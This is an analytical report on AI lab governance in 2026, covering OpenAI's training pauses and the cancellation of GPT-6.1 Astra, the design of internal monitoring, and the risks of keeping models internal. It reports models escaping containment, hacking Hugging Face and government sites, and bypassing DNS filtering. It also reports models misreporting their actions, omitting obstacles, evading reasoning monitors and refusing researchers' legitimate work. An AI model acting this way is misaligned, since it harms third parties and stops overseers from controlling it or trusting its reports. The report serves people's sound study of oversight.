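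Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI presented its arrangement as voluntary, unlike the order to Anthropic. But refusing would have been awkward, because the government had taken a competitor's best model off the market two weeks earlier. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it "keeps the best tools" from the people who need them. The White House cleared the model after technical tests and talks with executives, and OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began (Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

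This delay was less disruptive than Fable's suspension because most customers hadn't yet built anything on GPT-5.6. Holmberg doesn't mention the extra testing finding any faults, so it's unclear whether the two-week delay made the model safer or only reassured officials.

### Whether the head start was long enough

Software researchers usually give a program's makers 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. For a flaw that Anthropic reported on the day it announced Glasswing, that deadline would have been 6 July, but Anthropic released Fable generally on 9 June, after 63 days. Many flaws were still unrepaired, and Anthropic was now relying on Fable's classifiers, rather than on withholding the model, to keep attackers from using it to find and exploit them.

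Those two months clearly helped organisations that could fix their own code quickly. They helped volunteer maintainers much less, because finding flaws was no longer what held them back. A longer delay would have given them more time, but more people to check reports and write fixes might have helped them sooner. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

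Nobody knows how many attacks the delay prevented. Sceptics point out that the launch of GPT-5.5 caused no catastrophe, but OpenAI had put strict safeguards on the public version. We can't infer from that launch what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April without the safeguards it later built for Fable.

The episode also gives supporters of iterative deployment some evidence. Thousands of hours of testing missed a gap that outsiders found within days, and Anthropic could close it because it still hosted the model. But another company noticed the problem and the government forced the response, so this is not a clear case of a lab learning from use. If Anthropic had first released Fable only to Amazon and other partners for a few weeks, they might have found the gap before the public came to depend on the model. Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview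 for two months, but that did not test Fable's new safeguards.

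## Why did OpenAI pause training and cancel a release in 2026?

OpenAI paused some of its most important training twice in the second half of 2026 and cancelled a model it had planned to launch in October. It was reacting mostly to things its own models had done inside the company without being asked, whereas officials in the dispute over Claude Fable 5 worried about what attackers might do with the model.

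### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* adds that the attack involved compromised accounts on four services and led to a Senate investigation.

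OpenAI later checked whether the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the attack, and believes they would have. If so, the models were more dangerous in the lab than in public use, because OpenAI had deliberately weakened their safeguards there.

OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a narrower and safer way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It had focused on staff use of frontier models and on its biggest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The break-in happened during an evaluation, which was in neither category.

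### A model that might be Critical

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had critical hacking abilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and said that Astra had played no part in the break-in.

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated all its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High or below.

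OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. It also restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring it for risky actions whenever it worked as an agent, including in training and tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview four months earlier, but that decision was about who could use a finished model.

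By 1 September, OpenAI was sure enough to classify Astra as its first Critical model. *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, with far less output, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

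Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. It built one series of exploits that let it run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

These results show that Astra could do serious damage, but it is unclear whether a browser and an operating system count as the "many" critical systems in the definition. OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell just short. Instead, it chose the interpretation that put more demands on the company, shortly before a major launch.

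### The August pause and its costs

The two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which OpenAI revealed on 18 August, covered some of Astra's training. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems, test them with attacks and extend its monitoring. It said it slowed down because of the break-in and the early evidence about Astra, but gave no exact dates. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates OpenAI's first halt to July. If that halt was the two-week pause, it began before OpenAI knew that Astra might be Critical, so the break-in alone must have prompted it.

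OpenAI kept the largest reinforcement learning run, meant for future versions of Astra, on hold until 28 August, restarting it once the new security requirements were in place. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not quantify either. Its most specific figure was for monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. In the new system, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish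 that the alarm is false, or they are expected to pause the work.

The monitoring takes considerable computing power, which OpenAI is short of, so the August measures are more than symbolic. OpenAI will have to set aside that computing power in every later run that uses the monitoring, whereas the pause lasted only two weeks.

When OpenAI paused some of its training, Anthropic did not follow, although Anthropic was the company best known for caution and OpenAI the one best known for early release. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might make such a pause necessary.

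Anthropic's position had some logic, since a lab with better safeguards has less reason to pause. But it relied on the company's claim about its own safeguards, and that claim soon looked weaker. TechSpot reported that by late September Anthropic had admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. By the end of November, the company was delaying its own next model. The delay shows that this kind of assurance can become outdated within months. It doesn't prove that the August claim was false when Anthropic made it, because the company's models had grown stronger since then.

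### Why OpenAI thought Astra was safe enough

On 1 September, 25 days after its first warning, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It had considered both that an attacker could use the model to cause a cyber disaster and that the model could cause one by acting beyond its authority, even if nobody wanted it to.

OpenAI relied on several layers of protection against attackers, beginning with the model's own refusals. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it failed about a fifth as often. Refusals alone are still not a strong barrier, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore also depends on classifiers that block forbidden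 requests and on identifying accounts that repeatedly make them.

To test whether Astra would stay within its authority, OpenAI placed tempting targets around the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test its agents had been taking when they broke into Hugging Face. It then checked whether a model attacked the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, pursued those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In a separate test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had just rejected one of its actions.

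The improvement is impressive, but OpenAI had trained Astra with particular attention to respecting restrictions, and it based one of the tests on an accident it already understood. The results are therefore better evidence that OpenAI had fixed this failure than that Astra would avoid new ones. Zero failures also doesn't prove that Astra never misbehaves, because a model that misbehaved 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score in 100 such tests.

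OpenAI didn't rely on these results alone and added monitoring that can stop a task when Astra appears to exceed its authority. It also limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, followed by defenders in its Daybreak Blue access programme. Everyone else would get a version with more safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that these safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI released the model later that month as GPT-6 Astra.

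### The escape on 20 September

The new controls failed within three weeks. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model, still in training, was practising research questions that required web searches. OpenAI had blocked its access to the live internet and given it a stored copy instead. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the model found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to reach a public chatbot.

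TechSpot reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown didn't work, and nobody halted the run by hand until about two and a half hours later. The alert came well within OpenAI's August target of 30 minutes. If it was a highest-priority alert, the response took about five times as long as OpenAI's own procedure allowed.

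In its safety case for this work, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Only the second assumption was true. Because the argument was explicit, it was easy to see which part had failed, which supporters say is one of the main advantages of safety cases. But the argument had also given OpenAI confidence in a barrier that didn't hold.

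OpenAI stopped the affected run, decided not to continue training that model, and planned a new run with better alignment measures. It then extended the halt to all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any other use of them with tools. Condon reported that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

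OpenAI announced the wider halt on Friday 25 September, a few hours after it had disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. For example, they had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being asked. In its report, OpenAI attributed the halt to the escape rather than to these incidents, although the timing suggested a connection.

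OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the first run, to 1 October. The wider halt may have lasted only about a week. The public learned that training had resumed about three weeks later. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the announcement to a Friday, which was 23 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had changed its security before restarting.

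OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the same week as the escape. Both had already been trained, so pausing training didn't directly affect them.

### One model cancelled, another released

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched only weeks before. OpenAI had expected a major improvement, especially in tasks done without human help, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*. OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the company cancelled the release because the new model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

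These two faults are much worse together than apart. If a model oversteps but says so, a person can undo the damage and correct the model, but if it hides what it did, OpenAI can't learn from the mistake because nobody knows about it. The faults also matter more in a model that works alone for longer, since people check its work less often.

The cancellation seems to have had a limited effect on OpenAI's releases. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a system card for another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, and the company had also launched GPT-6.1 Sol by mid-November. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so customers waited less than two months for a new Astra. Still, OpenAI acted on its own test results, without any public failure, and gave up a product it had expected to sell within weeks.

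GPT-6.2 Astra's results were also mixed. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

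| Question | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Did it stay within its authority? | Less well than GPT-6 Astra | Better, in simulated workplace tasks |
| Was it open about its work? | Less accurate about its actions | More often silent about obstacles in two tests |
| What did OpenAI do? | Cancelled the release | Released it, with extra instructions in Codex |

OpenAI may well have applied the same standard both times. GPT-6.1 Astra got worse at both staying within its authority and being candid about its work, while GPT-6.2 Astra got better at the first and worse at part of the second. Failing to mention a missing file is also less serious than misreporting an action that nobody authorised. If so, OpenAI won't release a model that exceeds its authority more than the last one did, but will accept some loss of candour if it can mostly repair that loss.

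OpenAI's standard for release may also have slipped. By November it had already cancelled the release of one Astra model, and Anthropic was launching Claude Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz's commentary on the GPT-6.2 Astra system card quotes findings that seem more worrying than the omissions. The model showed more signs of detecting that OpenAI was testing it, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI relies on those monitors to catch a model that exceeds its authority, so evading them weakens one of the main safeguards behind the release.

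Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI changed its standard for release, because a lab normally publishes a system card only when it releases a model. GPT-6.2 Astra has one, but for the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the press has reported only two comparisons, without scores or the size of the differences. Publishing GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the same tests would reveal little of commercial value and would let people check whether the standard had changed.

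### The rules that followed

On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published its early guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The team that wants to train a model explains how it will keep the model aligned, contained and monitored. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

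The veto is a real change from the OpenAI Preparedness Framework, which lets the company's leadership overrule its safety advisers. Under the guidelines, training could start or continue only if the leaders all agreed. But they all work for OpenAI and would face the same commercial pressure. To counter that pressure, the guidelines make the executive in charge of a run personally responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and count this in performance reviews. They also call for OpenAI to publish its findings after a serious incident.

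Another guideline would automatically pause a run if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. As 卜 describes it, this rule would not have stopped the run on 20 September, because someone acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The problem was that the shutdown then failed.

OpenAI dealt with that problem more directly in November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and that the system automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has got online anyway. OpenAI can also halt the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The previous mechanism failed when it was needed, but if this one works, 35 seconds is a large improvement on two and a half hours.

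OpenAI also began to require one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before its release. The first review fills an important gap, because a lab that checks a model only before release has no formal point at which to decide whether its own employees should use it.

### What the framework required

The Preparedness Framework required some of what OpenAI did in the summer and autumn of 2026, but much of it was the managers' own decision. The framework requires adequate safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold, and some of Astra's training could not have continued without them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) is therefore partly right to describe the August slowdown as something the framework required.

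| Decision | What the framework required | What managers chose |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting work on Astra, 7 August | Safeguards during development if the model was Critical | To act while they could not yet rule it out |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | No pause of any set length | How long to stop, and which runs to include |
| Holding the largest run until 28 August | Adequate safeguards during development | How much evidence was enough to restart |
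| Releasing GPT-6 Astra, September | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | To accept that the safeguards met this test |
| Wider halt after the escape, September | Safeguards for any Critical model still in development | To stop all their most capable models at once |
| Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Nothing that made cancellation the only option | To drop the model instead of restricting or repairing it |

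The last row is less clear than the others. Once OpenAI had decided that a Critical model could cause severe harm by exceeding its authority, a successor that exceeded its authority more often might have failed the framework's test for release. But OpenAI explained the cancellation by comparing the two models, not by citing the threshold. It could also have added monitoring or offered the model to a few vetted users instead.

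On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The framework consists mainly of rules about dangerous abilities, but OpenAI's problems that summer came at least as much from what its models tended to do with abilities they already had. A model well below the Critical threshold could still break out of a badly secured test.

### Trial and error inside the lab

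At first, these decisions seem to count against iterative deployment. OpenAI withheld a model because of bad test results, and now says that developers should have to justify each frontier training run before continuing it. Supporters of caution also want developers to bear the burden of proof, but most of them had not asked for it this early.

However, OpenAI learned most of what it needed to know by running models and watching them fail. It paused, fixed the fault and continued, much as it had done in July with a long-running model given to some of its staff. That model was valuable enough to fix. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the model had done the mathematical work behind the disproof of a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI restored access even though the new monitoring still missed some minor violations. In one of these, the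 model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' computing resources.

OpenAI therefore moved iterative deployment inside the company and added a stricter test at each step. This is safer than learning the same lessons from hundreds of millions of users, as long as the failures stay inside the company. But they reached Hugging Face, which was not a customer testing a new product and had no chance to decide whether to take the risk.

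The method also depends on noticing failures quickly, and OpenAI's record on that is uneven. It detected the September escape in 15 minutes. But TechSpot reported that in June one of its agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website with Medicare statistics, and that the authorities did not learn of it until September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records. The company released GPT-5.6 to the public after the June incident but before the authorities knew about it.

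## Does withholding a model help if the lab keeps using it?

By November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether their newest models should ever reach the public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. They described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. One option was to keep such models for internal use only, and another was to stop training new ones. Under the first option, the lab would keep running a model where it had struggled to contain it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

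### What withholding leaves in place

Inside a lab, a model writes code, runs experiments and produces training data for later models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, describes the permissions this could require. To help train its successor, a model would have to read the lab's code and private research, write new code and run it on the lab's computers. The lab might also let it change the main codebase by itself, because people can't review code as fast as the model writes it. A model doesn't get this much access to an AI lab when ordinary customers use it.

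The internal version may also have weaker safeguards. Stix and colleagues point out that safeguards often make a model less capable, so a lab has a reason to loosen them for its own staff. Researchers also work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Stix and colleagues acknowledged in April 2025 that much of this was speculation, because outsiders knew so little about internal use. The weakened safeguards behind the Hugging Face break-in have since confirmed some of it.

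| Risk | Effect of withholding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders use the model for attacks or weapons | Removes most of it | They would have to steal the weights first |
| Rivals train on its answers | Removes most of it | Few answers leave the lab |
| Someone steals the weights | Leaves most of it | The lab still stores them, though perhaps in fewer places |
| An employee misuses the model | Leaves it | Staff have access, sometimes with fewer safeguards |
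| The model acts without permission | Reduces it | The model can't do so on customers' systems, but can still break out of the lab's |
| The model passes a fault to its successor | Leaves it, and may worsen it | Fewer people are looking for the fault |
| The lab gains power over everyone else | Worsens it | Only the lab has the model's help |
| A sudden advance surprises the public | Worsens it | People judge AI by the models they can use |

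Withholding suited Mythos Preview because Anthropic mainly feared what attackers would do with it. Withholding a model does much less to prevent sabotage by the model itself. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that, in the near term, the risk of sabotage by a model would probably be greatest inside major AI companies. A model there could influence how the company trains later models, and even the evidence about whether those models are safe.

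In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) argues that if a lab's monitors can't catch a model helping a user make a bioweapon, they can't catch a group of agents poisoning the next model's training data either. In his view, the problems a lab must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build its successor.

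Patel's claim is slightly too strong. Some models are unsafe for the public only because determined strangers will keep trying jailbreaks until one works, which a lab's engineers mostly won't do. A lab could use such a model safely in-house for months without safeguards fit for a general release. But Patel is right about models that deceive people or exceed their authority. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for those faults, which matter at least as much to a lab as to its customers. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give monitors a false version of it, so the current worry is partly about the models' own conduct.

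### How far ahead the private models are

Outsiders mostly estimate the gap between training and release by comparing release dates with executives' remarks. A forum comment, *If the trend toward long periods of internal-only deployment continues*, shows how little this can reveal. Amodei had said that Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, but he didn't specify which of its two versions he meant. The gap would be two to five months for the first version, released about seven months earlier, and six to nine months for the second, released about three months earlier. Even the correct figure would include time spent on further training and testing, so we still wouldn't know how long staff had been using the finished model.

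| System | Time between internal and public availability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6 months | OpenAI's statement, cited by Stix and colleagues |
| Voice Engine, an OpenAI speech model | More than a year | OpenAI's statement, cited by Stix and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 to 9 months, counted from training | The forum comment's reading of Amodei |
| Mythos Preview | About 3½ months until the public got a comparable model, Fable 5 | Anthropic's dates |
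| Best internal models, as of mid-2026 | 3 to 6 months expected | A guess in the forum post *Model access for third-parties* |

These figures don't show that the gaps have steadily lengthened. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for longer than Anthropic took to release a model of Mythos's class, and the forum commenter thought the gaps were steady or shrinking up to early 2025. But the length of a gap is a poor measure of how much more the private model can do.

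Researchers can measure the gap between open-weight models and public closed ones by giving both the same tests. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, a difference in ability similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the best private models are another three to six months ahead of public ones, a figure that does not come from a measurement, their total lead over open-weight models would be roughly seven to ten months.

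Labs also report that using their own models speeds up their work. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex, as saying that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release and had let OpenAI bring some plans forward by six months. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview made the company's staff four times as productive on average.

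Both companies benefit from sounding far ahead. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also refers to research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. And a fourfold gain in productivity doesn't mean AI advances four times as fast, because research also depends on computing power. Still, the statements agree with the public evidence. An unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, so Anthropic's private models can clearly do things that no one outside the company had managed.

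A lab can also create a gap in access without withholding a model. *Model access for third-parties* lists safeguards, high prices and limits on use among the causes of such gaps. In the discussion below the post, some safety researchers complained that Fable, which Anthropic had released, refused parts of their work, so they could not use all of its capabilities.

### The case against a long gap

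A lab that withholds a model but keeps using it could keep widening its lead. Stix and colleagues describe a lab that goes from having hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. It would use them to build a better model, which would do still better research. Selling access to the model might then earn less than keeping it private, and would also help rivals catch up. The lab could gain economic and political power without outsiders noticing or agreeing to it, which Stix and colleagues warn could disrupt democratic institutions.

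Patel thinks ordinary business reasons will also push labs toward using new models internally rather than releasing them. A release takes work on classifiers, interfaces, legal questions and cloud partnerships, and on model skills the lab doesn't need for its own research, such as designing slides. This work takes effort away from building the next model. If new models begin to replace office workers, each release might also provoke the public or the government, while internal use would attract much less attention.

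A fixed delay also matters more as progress speeds up. *Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with the AI Futures Project's forecasts of how much a model would speed up software research. The last column divides the first by the second.

| Speed-up from the lab's newest model | Speed-up from a model three months older | Advantage of the newest model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | About 2 times | 1.4 times |
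| 84 times | 9 times | 9 times |
| 1,700 times | 84 times | 20 times |

The later rows are very speculative, and the post's author expects them to exaggerate the gap, because most outsiders do work that AI speeds up less than it speeds up software research. But as long as progress accelerates, a three-month delay that hardly matters now could become decisive later.

A gap between internal and public models could also leave the public unprepared. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, another forum discussion, suggests that progress could feel continuous inside AI companies and discontinuous outside them. Staff would see every small improvement, but everyone else would see only the occasional release, each a bigger jump than the last. Governments and schools would then lose the chance to adjust gradually, which supporters of iterative deployment promise.

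In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 people gave a clear answer on whether labs would release models capable of AI research. Half expected labs to keep such models internal, and only four expected a public release. Those who expected wider access pointed to commercial pressure, leaks and the industry's habit of boasting.

Commercial pressure to release models has so far been stronger than pessimists expected. In June 2026, *Model access for third-parties* gave perhaps a 10% chance that Mythos-level models would be the last generation on general sale, and the labs have since released stronger ones. But these releases don't prove that the gap between public and internal models is small. One interviewee expected labs to train a very large model, keep it for their own use, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. Customers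 would then see regular improvements and might never learn how far ahead the original was.

### The time that defenders gain

The main reply is that withholding a model can protect people if defenders have better models than attackers. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a lab that can release a new AI system to everyone or give it to defenders first, which leaves attackers one generation behind. It applies this framework to five systems, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, and concludes that welfare depends on the difference in capability between the two sides rather than on how capable the systems are. On this view, a very dangerous model may do little net harm if defenders are far enough ahead.

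This is a good argument for a limited release such as Project Glasswing, but a much weaker one for internal use alone, because a hospital or a software maintainer gains nothing from a model that only the lab's staff can run. The lab could look for flaws for them, but Glasswing's experience with volunteer maintainers suggests that repairs would still be slow.

The head start is also short. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. It also found that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. The model did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A published fix can therefore show attackers where to look, and it protects users only once they have installed it.

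How long the head start from withholding a model lasts depends on the attacker. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 shortened the head start that any one US lab could get, at least against several types of actor. But some open models are hard to run. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after opening hosted access, and recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips to run it. Withholding a comparable model would delay a state only briefly, but would delay a small criminal group for longer if the group could neither get such hardware nor use a hosted copy.

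### What labs must disclose about internal use

Under its current policy, Anthropic must include an internal model in its regular Risk Reports if it judges that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this covers any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If such a model appears between reports and goes well beyond anything Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company has 30 days to publish an analysis.

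The rule was broader in February, when version 3.0 compared internal models with public ones and also counted the risk of chemical and biological weapons. Now, once Anthropic has analysed one powerful internal model, it can use another of similar risk without publishing anything new. That spares readers some repetition, but they may not know how many such models the company is running.

The 30 days start when Anthropic decides that a model qualifies, not when staff begin to use it. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos Preview 42 days after internal use began. This doesn't show that Anthropic broke its rule, but for those six weeks its public risk assessment, the February Risk Report, covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models and left out the strongest model in use.

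Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry limit what insiders, including chief executives, can do with the most capable models. This is one of the few safeguards aimed directly at the concentration of power, but Anthropic lists it among the measures it doesn't promise to take alone.

Besides the Preparedness Framework's rule for Critical models, OpenAI has a separate governance framework. Under that framework, it applies its risk process to internal deployment "in some cases", for risks from models getting around oversight. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

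Governments have also begun to ask developers for information about internal use. Charnock and colleagues explain that California requires developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use and submit quarterly summaries of their assessments. The EU's code of practice asks for a description of how a developer uses a model, including to develop other models. Neither specifies what details to give. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that most legal duties still begin when a company releases a system.

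Charnock and colleagues suggest asking how long internal models usually work without a person steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how much of the lab's internal computing goes to these models. Labs could publish summaries of the answers and give auditors the rest. Outside checks can find problems. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and discovered several new vulnerabilities. But publishing the computing figures could backfire if rivals saw a lab shifting resources to automated research and hurried to do the same.

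Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a lab may use a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel wants a stricter rule that would require the lab to have the model in public use for at least 90 days before using it this way. This would stop a lab from withholding a model as too dangerous for the public while using it to build the next one.

Patel's proposal would also give the lab a new reason to declare a model safe, because withholding the model would delay the lab's own research. Patel would let the public version refuse to do frontier AI research, to keep that ability from foreign rivals. Three months of public use might then reveal a lot about how the model treats customers but very little about how it behaves when building its successor.

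## How can outsiders tell whether a principle constrains a lab?

A principle constrains a lab if the lab would have acted differently without it. Outsiders can't observe what the lab would have done, so they have to infer it, and the obvious signs can be misleading. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview although its policy would have allowed a release, so a cautious decision doesn't show that a rule required it. Following a rule also doesn't show that the rule was demanding. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra under a rule that requires adequate safeguards, but OpenAI itself judged that they were adequate.

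### Questions to ask about a rule

An outsider can first ask whether the principle is specific enough for the lab to break. The frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 vary a lot in this respect. xAI listed thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", so it could ignore them all and still comply. OpenAI's promise to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks before deployment is nearly as hard to break.

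OpenAI drafted another part of the same framework well. It measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, so a new model doesn't fall below the threshold just because last year's models were dangerous too. (OpenAI's clause about rivals could still let it relax the safeguards.)

Outsiders should also check when the lab wrote the rule, because a rule written after a decision can't have constrained it. If the lab changed an older rule shortly before it would have applied, outsiders should ask what the lab had learned in the meantime. A late change doesn't prove bad faith, because the first real case often exposes a bad rule. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening unless the company publishes a log of its changes and the reasons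 for them. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes a section on changes to its thresholds and review rules since the previous report.

Almost any company rule can be waived, so how much it constrains a lab depends on who can waive it. If the people who want to release a model also decide whether the rule applies, the outcome mostly depends on their opinion. The vetoes in OpenAI's guidelines for frontier training make a waiver harder, and requiring the consent of someone outside the company would make it harder still.

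The hardest question is whether the lab would have acted the same way without the rule. If a rival with no such rule took the same precaution at the same time, the rule probably explains little of the lab's behavior. A lab may also have other motives. For example, if a lab cites its safety policy for delaying a launch by a month but is also short of the chips it needs to serve customers, the delay is weak evidence that the policy constrains it.

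Outsiders also need some way to check what happened. Anyone can try to get past a public model's classifiers, but outsiders can't tell how well a lab guards the model's weights unless the lab lets them inspect its security.

### What a costly signal shows

Finally, outsiders can ask whether the lab gave anything up to follow the rule. Any lab can announce that it cares about safety, so the announcement reveals little. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends looking for costly signals, which are statements or actions that the sender can't back out of without political, reputational or financial loss. The report describes four kinds, and the last column of the table applies them to decisions by AI labs.

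| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example from CSET | Similar step by a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public promise | A public commitment to test AI models | Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities | OpenAI's new security for its research systems |
| Installment costs | Over time | Continuing verification | OpenAI's continuous monitoring of its own models |
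| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some of the money | Investment in more interpretable models | Safety research that later makes a product more reliable |

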